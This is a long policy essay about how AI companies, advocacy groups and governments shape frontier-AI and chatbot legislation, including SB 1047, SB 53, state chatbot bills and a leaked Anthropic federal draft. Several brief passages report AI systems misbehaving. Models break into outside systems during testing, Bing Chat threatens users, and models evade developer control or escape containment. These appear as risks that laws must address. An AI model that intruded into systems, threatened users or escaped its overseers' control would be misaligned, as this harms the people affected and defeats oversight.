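Anthropic would let an agency act when a developer has not published the required reports, when an evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or when an assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also offers ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court for every remedy or forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk. The second restraint would leave the agency dependent on the findings of the developer and an evaluator the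 developer may have chosen. Anthropic recognizes this danger and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign some at random.

The proposal in the strictest of the three papers is still weaker than a licence, because a model goes on sale unless the agency finds a violation.

Google wants a new body, the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. It would be modeled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. Auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own framework, and the company could correct problems before the auditors finished their report. Google does not say whether FARO could stop a release. Google writes in the white paper that audits might later become compulsory, but Walker (2026) calls them voluntary in the announcement, *Read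 our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Gondwe thinks such a body could work if public-interest members held a majority on its board, the law guaranteed its funding and the public got summaries of the audits.

Lehane's September post goes further than the June plan in places. He wants governments to agree on "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", and says no option should be ruled out. He doesn't say who would order a stop, and he still points to the June plan as the path for Congress. He also warns that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", a position that would make it hard to propose strict rules for models anyone can download.

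### From company promise to legal duty

The published safety framework is the only instrument that all three companies propose without reservation, and it began as a company document. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three rest on "if-then" commitments. If tests show, for example, that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must strengthen its safeguards. Each company chose the danger level, ran the tests and could rewrite the document. When Anthropic introduced its policy, it assured customers that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude", its AI model.

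California legislators first tried to base a law on such documents in 2024. SB 1047, a broad bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required the largest developers to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* calls the bill narrow and says that large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might".

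SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the company-written safety framework but drops most of the earlier bill's other provisions. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Employees who raise serious concerns get legal protection. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, and OpenAI describes the three as sharing common requirements. By September 2026, according to Lehane, Massachusetts was also considering independent audits.

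California can now fine a company for ignoring its own safety framework, which in 2024 risked embarrassment. But the company writes the framework that the state enforces, so a developer can comply with that part of the law by promising little and keeping its promise. Lehane concedes much of this when he writes that frontier laboratories still "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

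### Did the frameworks keep stricter rules out?

Both chambers of California's legislature passed a ban on unsafe releases in SB 1047 in 2024, so that option was available to lawmakers at the time. SB 53, a year later, did not include the ban. It is hard to show that company frameworks contributed to the omission.

Developers' safety frameworks probably influenced the shape of SB 53. One possible reason, based on Hirsch and Shotts's work on drafting, is that a legislator will often choose a finished product over a rougher one that is closer to what she wants. The frameworks were finished in 2025, so a state could order companies to publish and obey documents that most of them already had, without needing an agency that knew how to test a model.

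However, anticipated reaction explains the missing ban at least as well, because the veto gave a sponsor reason to leave the ban out even if no company had ever published a framework. SB 1047 itself also relied on a protocol written by the developer, so the same template could support a much stricter law. Company lobbying may have helped bring about the veto, but that would be a different channel of influence.

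Without the frameworks, California might have ended up with no law. The nearest federal alternative to disclosure, the White House's March 2026 plan for AI legislation, was weaker. As Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* points out, the plan had no transparency or testing duties for frontier companies and no protection for whistleblowers.

The disclosure laws did not end the argument either. Before SB 53 became law, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom warning against a "patchwork" of state rules and asking him to align California's with national standards. In August 2026 it asked California to add rules to SB 53, which Fortune (2026) described as a break with the assumption that all companies want less regulation. Lehane says a recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to back some bills it had not endorsed before. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for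 mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connects the September call to incidents in which AI models from OpenAI and other developers got into outside systems during testing. OpenAI seems to have changed its position more because of new facts than because of anything it learned from publishing a framework.

The developers have a stake in how people tell this history. According to a commentary from Fudan University, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei credited the company with "helping to pass" the California, New York and Illinois measures and, in the same passage, told investors that early compliance was an advantage. That gave him a reason to exaggerate Anthropic's role, so his statement is good evidence that the company supported the laws but weak evidence that it influenced them.

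### How much proof a rule needs

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that policy needs evidence but argues that a high standard of proof can stop anyone from collecting it.

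They first argue that companies can withhold evidence of harm. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are also harder to measure. Researchers can easily catch a model that insults a group of people, but the same tests often miss subtler prejudice in its word choices. A safe record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded. Finally, much AI research comes from companies that a law would affect, or from academics who have taken their money.

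Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a model (for instance, by forbidding a certain use), from process rules, which limit how the developer goes about it (for instance, by requiring a risk assessment). They accept that missing information can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because process rules produce that information. They use the same distinction to defend compute thresholds. If a threshold triggers only registration, the harm from setting it badly is that some companies fill in unnecessary forms.

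Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, from registering models to reporting incidents. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one, a national AI safety institute. Anthropic and OpenAI now support many of the 15. But none of the three June papers proposes the measure most likely to cost a company money, which would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers when somebody sues. Casper and colleagues include that measure because it would give developers a reason to do more than fill in forms.

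People who favour evidence-based policy deny that they are asking for delay. Much of the criticism targets a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, as well as for evaluations and incident reporting. They have a sound argument for caution. Officials can't tell which rule to choose unless they know how much danger AI adds, which researchers call its marginal risk. For example, if the hardest step in making a biological weapon is getting the genetic material, requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders would protect people whether or not the attacker used AI, while licensing AI models might add little. A mistaken rule may also be hard to remove once companies and agencies have organised themselves around it.

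Casper and colleagues reply that five of the 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders. The article later carried a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't weaken the argument about DNA screening. Casper and colleagues also print remarks about AI next to similar ones from the old debates over tobacco and climate, and ask readers to guess which is which. The exercise is effective, but readers can't tell from the wording of a demand for more proof whether it is dishonest or right.

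The two camps have since moved closer. After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the 2024 article. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group counted any careful, systematic analysis as evidence because the science of testing AI was immature, and it recommended policies that would generate more evidence. This approach is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted. SB 53 became law three months after the report.

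The two sides still disagree about when a state knows enough to forbid something, and their agreement on process rules may itself narrow that debate. One side wants to wait for evidence and the other wants to pass rules that produce it. In 2025, neither side's main proposal was a power to stop a release. An official who read only this exchange could easily conclude that requiring disclosure was the more ambitious option.

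### When the same test is both rigorous and immature

Yew and Judge (2025) make the more pointed accusation, in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, that safety methods can help to change the law by turning officials' attention to voluntary standards that the industry controls. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that computer code can lower the cost of law to a company. Wu was writing about file-sharing programs, whose designers tried to get around copyright. He called this avoidance and distinguished it from efforts to change the law, such as lobbying, whereas Yew and Judge argue that safety methods can serve both purposes.

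Their main example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic says in its safety policy that such tests give "strong evidence" of what a model can do, and OpenAI calls its own tests "science-backed". But the same companies have stressed how young the science is when governments have proposed rules. OpenAI told officials in 2023 that they should help these "nascent" methods mature. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of SB 1047 in 2024 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies also help pay for some of the research on these tests. More research makes the tests look more rigorous, which makes the voluntary commitments look sufficient.

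Both descriptions of the tests can be true. A test may reliably show that one model can do something dangerous and still fail to show that another can't. The difficulty is that the companies draw different conclusions from this uncertainty depending on whether a developer or a government is making the decision. If a test is good enough for a developer to judge a release safe, it is hard to see why it isn't good enough for a government to judge one unsafe. One could answer that a developer can reverse its decision in a day and a legislature cannot, but that supports flexible rules more than voluntary ones.

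Yew and Judge describe how safety methods can affect a policy debate. They don't claim that the methods fail or that companies adopted them in bad faith. They have little evidence that the methods led a particular official to drop a particular rule, so much of their paper concerns possible effects. In their best-documented case of a request being granted, Google asked the European Union in 2021 to exclude free and open-source software from the AI Act. The final law exempts much of it, though others surely made the same request.

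The 2026 papers also fit the theory less well than the 2023 and 2024 letters. Anthropic still calls AI evaluation a young discipline, but it now wants the results to carry legal consequences. OpenAI says governments have no reliable way to measure recursive self-improvement, and concludes that CAISI should treat the problem as urgent. Google comes closest to the older pattern. It would start with audits of whether companies follow their own procedures and leave compulsory model tests until standards exist.

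### Who teaches the staff

Few congressional aides can judge a dispute over model testing unaided, so it matters who explains it to them. Some of the help comes in writing, including the formal comments that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines, and some comes in person. In late May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit linked to a technology trade association, flew a dozen aides to Austin. Over three days, executives of firms including Dell, Google and Nvidia briefed the aides and joined them for tours and dinners. Shaw reports that the aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force.

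Obernolte and Trahan released their draft four days after the aides came home. The trade association praised the draft, which would stop states from passing new AI regulations for three years. But at 269 pages, the draft is too long to have been written in four days. It also requires outside safety audits of large developers twice a year, while the association, by Shaw's account, has lobbied for voluntary standards. The trip shows that companies with an interest in the bill had the attention of the people working on it at a useful moment. Showing that the trip changed the bill would require a version from before the trip.

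Donors who worry about AI catastrophes have paid for much longer-lasting help. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and pays for their time there. Much of its money has come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker founded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in October 2023 that these fellows were working in offices central to AI policy, and quoted critics who feared they would prioritise catastrophic risk over problems such as bias and fraud.

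Unlike a trade association's members, a safety donor usually has no product for the law to restrict, but the difference is only partial here because Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. The fellowship gives more access than the Austin trip. A fellow spends months in the office, reads the drafts and may write some of them, while the aides in Austin got three days. Fellows may also add to the options considered by giving an office enough expertise to draft something no company has offered. Whether they do is as undocumented as the effect of the trip, and the fellows' drafts warrant as much scrutiny as the Austin dinners.

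## Drafting bills and amendments for legislators

Besides briefing legislative aides, companies can draft legislative text for them. Model legislation is bill text that people outside a legislature write for legislators to adopt. Outsiders can also offer amendments to existing bills. Legislators can refuse either one, but they often have good reasons to accept.

### Help for allies who are short of time

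The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff set out those reasons in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). Earlier theories had treated lobbying as a trade of money for votes, or as an attempt to change legislators' minds. Neither explained why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff argued that these allies lack time, staff and expertise, so a lobbyist who brings research, political intelligence and draft text lets them do more of what they already wanted to do. They called this help a subsidy, since it makes one of a legislator's goals easier to pursue without changing the goals themselves.

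Drafting help for one bill can lead a legislator to drop another that she considers more important. Suppose a senator values a licensing bill for AI models at 10 points and a chatbot safety bill at 7. Her staff have 100 hours before the filing deadline, and she values every 20 hours left over for other work at 1 point. The licensing bill would take all 100 hours and the chatbot bill 80, so she chooses licensing, for 10 points against 8. Then a company gives her a finished chatbot bill that her staff need only 20 hours to check. She now chooses the chatbot bill because it is worth 11 points, 7 for the bill and 4 for the spare time. Nobody writes the licensing bill, even though she still thinks it matters more and the company never argued against it.

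The theory fits best when the legislator and the lobbyist want the same thing. In AI policy, they may agree on the subject of a bill but disagree about whom it should cover. A senator who wants to protect children from chatbots may accept a draft from a company that wants the protections to apply to every chatbot except its own. An aide who is too busy to write the bill may also miss the definition that creates the exception. Legislatures employ lawyers to put members' ideas into legal form, but those lawyers don't usually choose the policy.

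### From a request to a law

The demand for drafting is large. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 bills in 34 states and three federal proposals on chatbots alone.

Options can drop out at every step between a request and a law. If a congressional office asks a company to turn its published plan into bill text, the draft will contain no options beyond those in the plan. The drafter then shows the text to others, privately or in public. Opponents can object to a private draft only if they find out about it. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their federal AI bill as a discussion draft, which LawAI, a legal research group, describes as meant to start a conversation and gather feedback. They also opened a public inbox for comments, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*.

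Once a legislator introduces a bill, other members can amend it. California's SB 243, a 2025 bill by Senator Steve Padilla, required chatbots to remind users that they were not talking to a person, with a reminder every three hours for minors. It also required companies to refer users who mentioned suicide to a crisis service. Governing reported that the bill had narrowed considerably since its first version and lost the support of at least one national association. Legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, so anyone can trace what was removed after its introduction, but it is much harder to find out what a drafter left out before then.

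### SB 1047 and its amendments

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, began with advocacy groups. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. Its sponsors, which in California are outside groups that propose or promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Fortune (2024) reported that by late August 2024 the bill required yearly outside audits and incident reports to the attorney general, who could seek up to $50,000 for a first violation and a further $100,000 for later ones.

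Anthropic proposed amendments that summer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the work in a post on X in December 2026. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news article, contains a full translation of the post. Amodei wrote that all the large AI companies detested the bill, and that it would almost certainly have failed unless at least one of them was at least neutral on it. He drew up several alternative designs, discussed them with Wiener's team, had Anthropic's lawyers formalise one and wrote most of the letter proposing the changes. He also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, and he phoned the governor.

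Wiener said in August 2024 that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. The amended bill no longer created a state agency for frontier models, and it limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done harm. Anthropic's letter and both versions of the bill were public, so there is unusually good evidence that a developer changed the bill's text. The bill still did not become law, and according to Amodei, the other companies still found it too strict after the changes.

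According to KQED, Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, the weaker law that followed in 2025. Amodei wrote that an earlier, stronger draft by Anthropic was one of the inputs to the bill, and that Wiener, the bill's author, then made compromises so that at least one other large developer would stay neutral. If he is right, SB 53 lost provisions before it passed because other developers opposed them or were expected to. That would help explain why the law contains no ban on unsafe releases. But Amodei did not name the provisions, and he is an interested party, so Wiener's working drafts would be better evidence.

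The result fits a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed to gain support, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Company resistance could explain this, but so could legislators' own preference for modest bills.

### Google and the state chatbot bills

SB 243 became law in 2025. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported in September that bills in several states, including Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington, largely followed SB 243, which consumer advocates consider friendly to industry. NPR also found that technology companies had contributed heavily to many state chatbot bills, and that some of the resulting laws exempt a majority of the most popular chatbots.

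Some of the demand for these laws came from bereaved families. Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, whose daughter died by suicide in 2023 after using AI chatbots, approached state lawmakers because she wanted to help design a law to protect other children. When people are already asking for chatbot rules, a company that supplies wording only has to influence which chatbots the rules cover.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared six such bills with a law Oregon had just passed. All six shared the law's structure but changed it in similar ways.

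Five of them exempted chatbots built into another service. Under such a rule, a standalone companion app would have to remind a 14-year-old that it is not human and respond properly if she mentioned suicide. An assistant within a social network or search engine might have no such duty, even if she sent it the same message. Transformer noted that the exemption could cover popular chatbots from Meta and Google.

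The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive let only the state attorney general enforce the law. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said that attorneys general often lack the staff and money to do so. Companies have long argued that private suits encourage frivolous claims.

The bills also limited when the extra protections for children apply. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Arizona's covered only "an account holder who is a minor", so a company might escape the duties towards a child who uses a free chatbot without an account. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to Hawaii's wording because it thought the rule could push companies to check everyone's age and collect more personal data.

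The table shows these bills alongside the states that *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists as having passed chatbot laws by June 2026.

| Bill | Exempts chatbots inside other services | Google publicly supported it | State had a chatbot law by June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2311 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colorado HB 1263 | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Georgia SB 540 | No | Not reported | Yes |
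| Hawaii SB 3001 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Idaho SB 1297 | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google's public support did not obviously help a bill pass, though six bills are far too few to tell. A state may also have passed a different bill from the one Google supported, or removed the exemption first. One person who had talked to Colorado lawmakers told Transformer that they might remove it. Nebraska's bill looked dead in March, so the law there may have come from another text.

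The six bills look alike because they are based on the Oregon law, but they also depart from it in the same places. Those changes probably had a common source, which could have been a company, a trade group or one legislator whose bill the others copied. NPR stated in its headline that Google is drafting such laws, but Transformer's evidence is more limited. A Google representative suggested changes to Hawaii's bill at a public hearing on March 18, and Google backed the bills in three states. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on particular provisions.

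A company can have a great deal of influence on legislation without writing a whole bill. If it offers six legislatures the same definition and each writes the rest of its own bill, the definition may matter more than everything else in the text.

### OpenAI and Adam's Law

In September 2026, Newsom signed a stricter California chatbot law, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) described how Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked on the bill with its authors, Padilla and Assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. A person familiar with the talks said they were sometimes heated but could not disclose which points caused the most trouble.

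OpenAI described its role as education. It explained how current models work and that ChatGPT differs from social media because it has no endless feed and, according to the company's data, most teenagers use it for specific projects. A legislator could reasonably need to know this, but the argument also suits a company that does not want rules designed for social networks.

The law requires crisis support inside the app, age verification, parental controls, limits on advertising aimed at children and a way to report incidents. Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against certain outputs, including encouragement of self-harm, sexual material, romantic role-play and emotional manipulation that isolates users from family and friends. OpenAI, which had favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier, supported this one even though it could cost the company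 money in court. O'Leary said she expected the law to set the standard for young people's safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Each had its own concerns, and Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18. That exemption is defensible because much of the law concerns children, but banning minors in a company's terms does not keep all of them out, and some of the law's protections would also help adults. Anthropic's exemption therefore deserves the same scrutiny as the one for chatbots inside Google's and Meta's services.

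It is much harder to tell what OpenAI changed. The finished law shows what the companies failed to stop, including liability, but identifying what they blocked would require the proposals the authors brought to the talks and the changes each company requested.

### Anthropic's federal draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had offered to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

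Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk met every part of a test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a model that evades its developer's control, or a cyberattack.

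A model that could help an attacker kill 40 people would not meet this test and would stay on sale. The same is probably true of a model that seemed likely to enable a far deadlier attack in two years. A model that helped criminals steal $5 billion would meet the test only if a court counted the theft as a cyberattack.

Even when a model met the test, the Commerce Department could not stop it alone. Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models periodically, and an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department. The department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would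 also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

The evaluators could certify themselves. A developer could pay its own evaluator, provided the payment did not depend on the findings. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

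*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. Hashim added that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, a limit absent from the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the draft would have created a reversion point that only Congress could raise.

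Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. His main objection was that a weak federal law could prevent stronger ones just as public concern was growing.

The draft was also narrower than the June framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so anyone who read only the draft would have missed the framework's stricter options. The framework included several designs for blocking a release, and the draft used one that requires the agency to go to court. The draft also let evaluators certify themselves, where the framework had suggested government ratings. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would have left state rules in place unless Congress matched Anthropic's proposals.

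### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his answer with objections. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to know what the June framework would look like as a bill, so Anthropic had put its ideas into legislative language for a small number of offices already working on the subject.

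He said that the damage and casualty thresholds came "directly from existing standards in California law". The numbers match, but SB 53 uses them to help define the catastrophic risks that a developer's safety framework must address, while Anthropic's federal draft uses them to limit when a court may stop a model. If the threshold is too high, a company leaves some risks out of its framework under the California law, but a dangerous model stays on the market under the federal draft. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

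On blocking, Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, and agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace safety law lets an official get a temporary court order without giving notice first. He thought frontier AI needed at least that much speed, because some mistakes would be permanent. He also noted that the government could already stop a model in practice, as it had with Fable 5 in June. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, but Stanciuc reported that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because the June order relied on export controls.

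Cimino promised to revise the draft's limits on states, including those on evaluator standards and on rules about a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any bill that doesn't constrain regulation. If so, part of the draft's weakness may reflect what Anthropic expected legislators to accept.

In a December post, Amodei confirmed that some congressional offices had asked for the text. He took responsibility for two mistakes, writing that Anthropic should not have packaged the language so that it looked like a complete bill and that the part on state law was too broad. He had not read the draft because Anthropic was not making a serious attempt to pass it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported his view that the company's regulatory position had not changed.

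In October an Anthropic spokesperson had said of the same draft, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." A company can support a set of policies without pushing a particular text, so the statements don't strictly contradict each other. But an aide who received a finished-looking bill from Anthropic had little reason to treat it as a rough exercise. Amodei also insisted that Anthropic had advocated the same things in private as in public, which is hard to reconcile with his admission that the draft overrode too much state law.

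He defended the court procedure by arguing that an agency that can block any model at will may never develop a rigorous process and may end up approving too much, while one that must justify itself to a judge has to be careful. That is a serious argument for the procedure, but it does not explain why the judge should have to consider the harm from blocking a model and not the harm from releasing it.

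华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, collected reactions from people who objected to Anthropic drafting legislation at all. Republican Representative Thomas Massie posted a list of six steps that starts with chief executives drafting laws to regulate themselves and ends with harm to consumers. He put AI at about the third step. Amodei had written in his own post that regulatory capture is real in some industries but that critics apply the idea to AI in a way that makes little sense.

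### Bills from advocacy groups

Advocacy groups, as well as companies, write bills for legislators. More than 70 organisations have endorsed one model bill, Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*. It treats chatbots as products, so a company would be liable for a harmful chatbot much as a carmaker is for a faulty airbag. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), an updated version, lists among its supporters local groups in Georgia and Oregon, two states that now have chatbot laws.

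Advocates have also written bills on advanced AI. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a "Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act", which Mowshowitz (2024) reviewed in *RTFB*. *Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Wasn't Actually Drafted in the US* (Bolt, 2026), an article in the conservative outlet Townhall, reported that Senator Sanders's AI bill came from London, apparently with the advocacy group ControlAI's involvement. If that is accurate, voters have as much reason to want to know about it as about a company's draft.

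These drafts can restore options that a company's subsidy pushed out. If an advocacy group gives the senator in the earlier example a finished licensing bill that also takes 20 hours to check, her staff can check both bills in 40 hours, so she no longer has to choose between them. Legislators get this benefit only if groups with different aims can all afford to draft bills.

### Comparing the drafts

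The cases differ most in how early outsiders could see the text.

| | SB 1047 amendments | State chatbot bills | Adam's Law | Anthropic's federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who requested the text | No known request; Anthropic offered it | Unknown | Unknown; the authors negotiated with companies | Congressional offices, according to Anthropic |
| Was it public? | Yes | The bills were; any company drafts were not | The bill was; the negotiations were not | Only after the leak |
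| What it left out | A state agency and some lawsuits before harm | In five of six, chatbots inside other services | Anthropic, which bars minors | Standards for evaluators; state power to suspend models |
| Could rivals seek changes? | Yes | Yes, once legislators introduced the bills | Yes; four other companies took part | Not until the leak |

Publicity did not always lead to correction. Anthropic promised to revise its draft within days of the leak, although no legislator had introduced it. The chatbot bills were public and had hearings, yet NPR still found broad exemptions in laws that passed. A critic may have to read dozens of bills in dozens of states to catch one definition.

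Rival developers can act as a check on one another when their interests differ. Anthropic split with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Legislators there could hear informed arguments from both sides. This check is weaker when each developer can bargain for its own exemption, as Anthropic did over Adam's Law.

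Legislators can still consider an option that a draft leaves out. The FRONTIER Act already contained standards for evaluators when Anthropic's draft omitted them, so that option remained available to Congress. The state chatbot bills are more worrying. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was promoting an alternative in Hawaii, feared that after passing a weak bill, legislators would feel "they fixed the problem" and move on.

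Amodei believes the opposite about SB 53. He wrote that its passage allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company then played a key part in Illinois's law. California's chatbot laws partly support his view. The state passed the narrow SB 243 in 2025 and the much broader Adam's Law a year later, and Padilla was an author of both. But California was free to legislate again. A federal law like Anthropic's October draft would take much of that freedom from states, and it would not let the Commerce Department raise the standards instead.

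## Moving the decision to another venue

A federal law that limits what states may do also changes who decides. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, is the standard account of why that matters. It calls the institution that decides an issue its venue. Each venue has its own members, procedures and powers, so a proposal that one venue considers may never come up in another.

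Civilian nuclear power was one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress controlled nuclear policy, and both presented the technology as progress. Opponents had little hope of winning there, so they took their case to licensing hearings, courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Those bodies asked about safety and cost, which worsened the technology's reputation and drew in more institutions. Baumgartner and Jones called this search for a friendlier institution "venue shopping", and the losing side in a policy debate has the most reason to do it.

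A state legislature can give parents a right to sue a chatbot company, which a federal agency cannot do on its own. A federal testing centre can draw on classified intelligence about what a model might do, which a state regulator usually can't. Moving the decision can therefore remove an option without anyone arguing against it. Companies that dislike state bills lobby the federal government, and advocates who make no progress in Congress turn to the states.

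### From the moratorium to the executive order

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override, or preempt, state AI laws. More than 781 AI bills were then pending in the states, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). That May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI, without placing new safety duties on developers in return. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but Congress did not pass that either.

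President Trump then turned to a venue he controlled. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. EPIC denied that the commission could preempt state laws either.

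An order that cannot repeal state laws can still make them harder to pass or keep. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill on frontier AI in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that it died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. In Colorado, the legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. EPIC said the replacement, which relies on notices, removed many of the safety and testing requirements.

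Both cases look like anticipated reaction, but Utah is the clearer example. Colorado might have weakened its original law anyway, since the governor had asked for changes when he signed it in 2024. The federal government applied the pressure in Utah, and a frontier developer joined it only in Colorado. Anyone who blames developers for the Utah bill's failure would have to show that they were behind the letter.

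ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that, despite the threats, states overall were regulating AI more six months after the president's warning. Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

### From a broad ban to a narrow one

An executive order can't give developers one national rule, so the effort to get one returned to Congress. According to LawAI, Representative Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption before he persuaded Representative Trahan. Trahan wrote that she came to support the bill because of the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities.

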